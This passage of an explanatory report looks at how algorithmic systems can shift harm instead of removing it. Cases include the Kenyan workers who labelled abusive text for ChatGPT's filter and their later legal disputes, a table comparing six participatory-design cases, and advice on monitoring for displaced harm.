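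Third, one measure may improve while another, which nobody records, gets worse. This requires the two to compete, as attributes do in the model of incomplete goals. In the welfare office, raising the threshold might cut wrongful flags from 60 to 40 but miss errors in 15 more applicants' claims, which then grow into large debts. If the office counts only wrongful flags, it will report a success.

Staff and contractors may also end up with extra work when a system needs labour that its designers haven't budgeted for and workers can't easily refuse to do it. At Duke, for example, nurses had to persuade doctors to act on the sepsis warnings. Outsourcing makes this burden easier to overlook, because the client receives an invoice but doesn't see the working conditions.

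Finally, people may change their behaviour in response to the system. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst et al., 2019) calls this the ripple effect. It requires people to know or guess something about how the system works and to have room to adjust. Suppose applicants hear that the welfare office's model flags people who have had several addresses, and some eligible people decide not to apply because they have moved a lot. Wrongful flags might fall from 60 to 40 because fewer of the people most likely to be wrongly flagged are applying. The test above would count this as a reduction, even though the people who decided not to apply now get no benefits.

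Indirect effects can also be helpful. For example, regular calls from nurses may have made Duke's doctors more alert to sepsis. Some predicted effects never appear, such as the feared fall in living-donor kidney transplants.

### Labelling abusive text in Kenya

The making of ChatGPT shows how several of these routes can operate together. OpenAI had trained its earlier model, GPT-3, on hundreds of billions of words from the internet, and the model sometimes produced violent, sexist or racist text. OpenAI wanted a separate program to detect such text before it reached users. It needed labelled examples to train that program, so in November 2021 it began sending tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with workers in Nairobi. Some passages described child sexual abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail.

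Perrigo (2023) investigated the project in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, using payslips, internal documents and interviews with four of the workers. About three dozen people worked in three teams covering sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Three employees said Sama expected them to read and label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at 70. Passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000. A worker would have about two minutes per passage at 250 a shift, and nearly eight at 70.

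The most junior labellers, who made up most of the teams, took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour, when the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. Senior staff who checked their work could earn up to $2. Sama disputed these pay figures, saying workers could earn from $1.46 to $3.74 after tax, but it would not say which jobs paid the most. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors.

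All four workers said the job had left them mentally scarred. One had recurring visions after reading a particularly graphic passage. They said the counselling was rare and unhelpful, and one said managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual sessions. Sama replied that staff could see licensed therapists individually or in groups at any time. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health. It also said it had understood that workers could opt out without penalty and that their exposure to explicit content would be limited.

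Four interviews can't show how many of the labellers were harmed or how badly. But the accounts are specific, and it would be surprising if reading such material all week had no effect.

### Did the filter reduce harm or move it?

ChatGPT's filter for abusive text probably both reduced harm and moved it to other people. ChatGPT had more than a million users within a week of its launch, and the filter made each of them less likely to see abusive text. This may be a large reduction if harm is measured by how many people encounter such text. But a few dozen people read a lot of it instead, so the filter also concentrated serious harm on a small group that a test of the chatbot's answers would never include.

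Much of the harm to the labellers was avoidable. OpenAI valued the contracts at about $150,000 in total, enough for 12,000 hours of work at $12.50 an hour. Doubling the labellers' take-home pay of $1.32 an hour for all those hours would have cost about $16,000 before tax. By January 2023, OpenAI was reportedly in talks with investors that would value it at $29 billion. Higher pay would not have made the passages less disturbing, but shorter shifts and better counselling might have made the work easier to bear.

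Companies can also use technical methods to reduce how much workers have to read. Anthropic's Constitutional AI uses a model to do some of the judging, which should spare some workers, although people may still have to check the model's choices.

The labellers participated in making ChatGPT only in the sense that they worked on it. Ajmani and colleagues describe meaningful participation as a ladder. People first need enough information to decide whether to take part, then the freedom to agree or refuse, and then some ability to shape the result. Even if Sama's workers could refuse, those who moved to other projects lost a monthly bonus of about $70, nearly 30% of a junior labeller's basic pay and bonus combined.

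The labellers had little influence over the result either. One asked OpenAI's researchers whether to count a story as sexual violence when a character's consent was ambiguous, and the document Perrigo saw contains no reply. They knew about problems with the filter's training data and their own working conditions, so consulting them might have improved both.

Sama's decision to stop working for OpenAI removed a psychological harm to its labellers but left them poorer. The company cancelled all its OpenAI projects in February 2022, eight months early. It said OpenAI had asked it to collect images in illegal categories, which OpenAI called a miscommunication. Employees said managers had also blamed a TIME investigation into Sama's work for Facebook. Most of the labellers moved to lower-paid work and others lost their jobs. When managers said they wanted to protect staff from such content, workers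 replied that the work had been a way to provide for their families.

### Lawsuits, a union and layoffs

The main lawsuits over Sama's working conditions involve Facebook moderators, not the ChatGPT labellers, but they could help decide who is responsible for outsourced workers. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in May 2022. A larger group sued in March 2023 after Sama dismissed more than 180 moderators. That June, a judge ruled that Facebook was their "true employer", according to *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) by Foxglove, a group that supports the moderators.

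Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it, but lost on appeal in September 2024. ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* reports that about 185 moderators were by then seeking $1.6 billion. According to the broadcaster DW, Meta said it requires its partners to provide industry-leading conditions, and Sama said it had followed local labour law and provided mental health services.

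Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the court ordered a Meta director to appear for cross-examination about her affidavit. The ruling was procedural, and nearly four years after Motaung sued, the court had still not decided whether the companies harmed the moderators.

In May 2023, more than 150 moderators working for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, formed a union, which Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya* describes as the first of its kind in Africa. A separate group, the Data Labelers Association, had 1,100 members by June 2026.

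*Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that Sama took its problem to Kenya's president, William Ruto. The Standard's *Ruto's push to protect Big Tech sparks constitutional showdown* quotes Ruto telling a meeting that "we have changed the law, so nobody will take you to court again". He also said the company had planned to move to Uganda. Tech workers challenged the bill in the High Court, arguing that the Senate had passed it unconstitutionally, according to *Kenya* (Nderi, 2025).

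Supporters of holding client companies liable say it would protect workers. Opponents told the newspaper Nation that it could drive away foreign firms and their jobs, and events in 2026 give this worry some weight. Meta ended its contract with Sama, which planned to lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). In *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns*, the labour rights group Equidem accuses Meta of walking away instead of correcting the harm. The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused Meta's decision. But if the same work has moved to a country with weaker protection, the harm has moved with it, and figures from Kenya alone would show an improvement.

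Conditions for those still doing data work in Kenya seem to be poor. In a survey of 57 data workers described in WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026), six in ten found their work mentally exhausting. Most earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, but only two in ten men and none of the women earned enough to cover living and work-related costs. The survey was small and voluntary, and took place during the layoffs, which probably affected the answers. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in November 2026 The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, called for compensation for data workers and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

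### The six cases compared

None of the six cases with some form of involvement produced a documented benefit without also leaving someone out, as the table shows.

| Case | Who was asked | Could they refuse? | What improved | What worsened | Who was absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food donation | Staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors | No | Evenness of donations, in a simulation | Donations to the best-served organisations | People who eat the food |
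| Sepsis alerts | Doctors and nurses | Partly, through clinical leaders | Reported compliance with treatment rules | Nurses' hidden workload | Patients |
| Kidney allocation | Doctors, patients and the public | No, though patients and families had board seats | Racial gaps in transplant rates, at first | Children's waiting times | Probably most patients without a specialist |
| Child welfare | Professionals and community groups, then call screeners | No | Racial gap in investigations | Investigations without a removal, among the highest-risk reports | Affected parents, as far as records show |
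| Welfare checks | An advisory council that included benefit recipients | No | Gap between Western and non-Western applicants, in tests | Wrongful flags for women and Dutch nationals, in the pilot | Elected councillors, until the pilot |
| Chatbot rules | About 1,000 American adults | No | Scores on a bias test | Harmlessness ratings, slightly | People outside the United States |

Some entries under "What worsened" are worse than others. Fewer donations to an organisation that had been getting far more than its share may be what a fair system should produce. Children's longer waits for kidneys are harder to justify, because nobody intended them. The table can't show that involvement caused the improvements or the losses.

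### What separates reduction from displacement

Harm is more likely to fall when the old practice was wasteful or mistaken. That is why the simulated system in Pittsburgh could both spread donations more evenly and shorten drives. In Allegheny County, the rates of measured errors fell for both Black and White children, although the tool may not have caused all of the decline. Of all the cases, this one is closest to the change from 40 and 20 to 20 and 20.

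Harm is more likely to move elsewhere when people compete for something scarce, as patients do for donor kidneys, or when designers correct one gap but not the others, as they did in Amsterdam.

The difference seems to have depended more on what was being allocated, and how badly the old system had allocated it, than on how much say participants had. Although Pittsburgh's stakeholders shaped the model itself and Allegheny's records show little influence from the public, both cases have some evidence of reduced harm.

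Monitoring can detect displacement only if it covers people nobody was trying to help and measures nobody was trying to improve. An agency should therefore record the number and rate of errors for each group, and the gap between groups, before and after a change. It should include groups that did not ask for the change. Participants can help choose these groups, especially if the agency asks them before launch what they expect to lose and who else might lose something.

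Small samples make it difficult to tell whether harm has shifted to another group. Suppose wrongful flags in group B rise from 20 to 30, with 500 applicants in each period. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time, even if the model treated the group as before. With 2,000 applicants in each period and the same error rates, it would occur less than 1% of the time. A short pilot may therefore miss a real shift or appear to show one that didn't happen.

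To find false negatives, staff have to check people the system did not flag. If a model leaves 800 applicants unflagged, staff could examine a random sample of 200. If the model should have flagged six of them, that would suggest it missed about 24 of all 800.

Other harms do not appear in the system's own data. To detect a ripple effect, a welfare office would need to know whether eligible people had stopped applying, perhaps by comparing applications with income records. The Colorado child welfare trial used data on hospital admissions, which the agency did not control. To detect harm to workers, a company would need to track hours, pay and health among its contractors' workers as well as its own staff, and keep doing so when the work moves to a new contractor or country. Contractors have a reason to report good news, so someone independent should interview the workers.

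Monitoring can itself do harm if checking an unflagged applicant means demanding bank records or visiting their home. Reviewing existing files, as Amsterdam's staff did in their first test, can avoid some of this harm.
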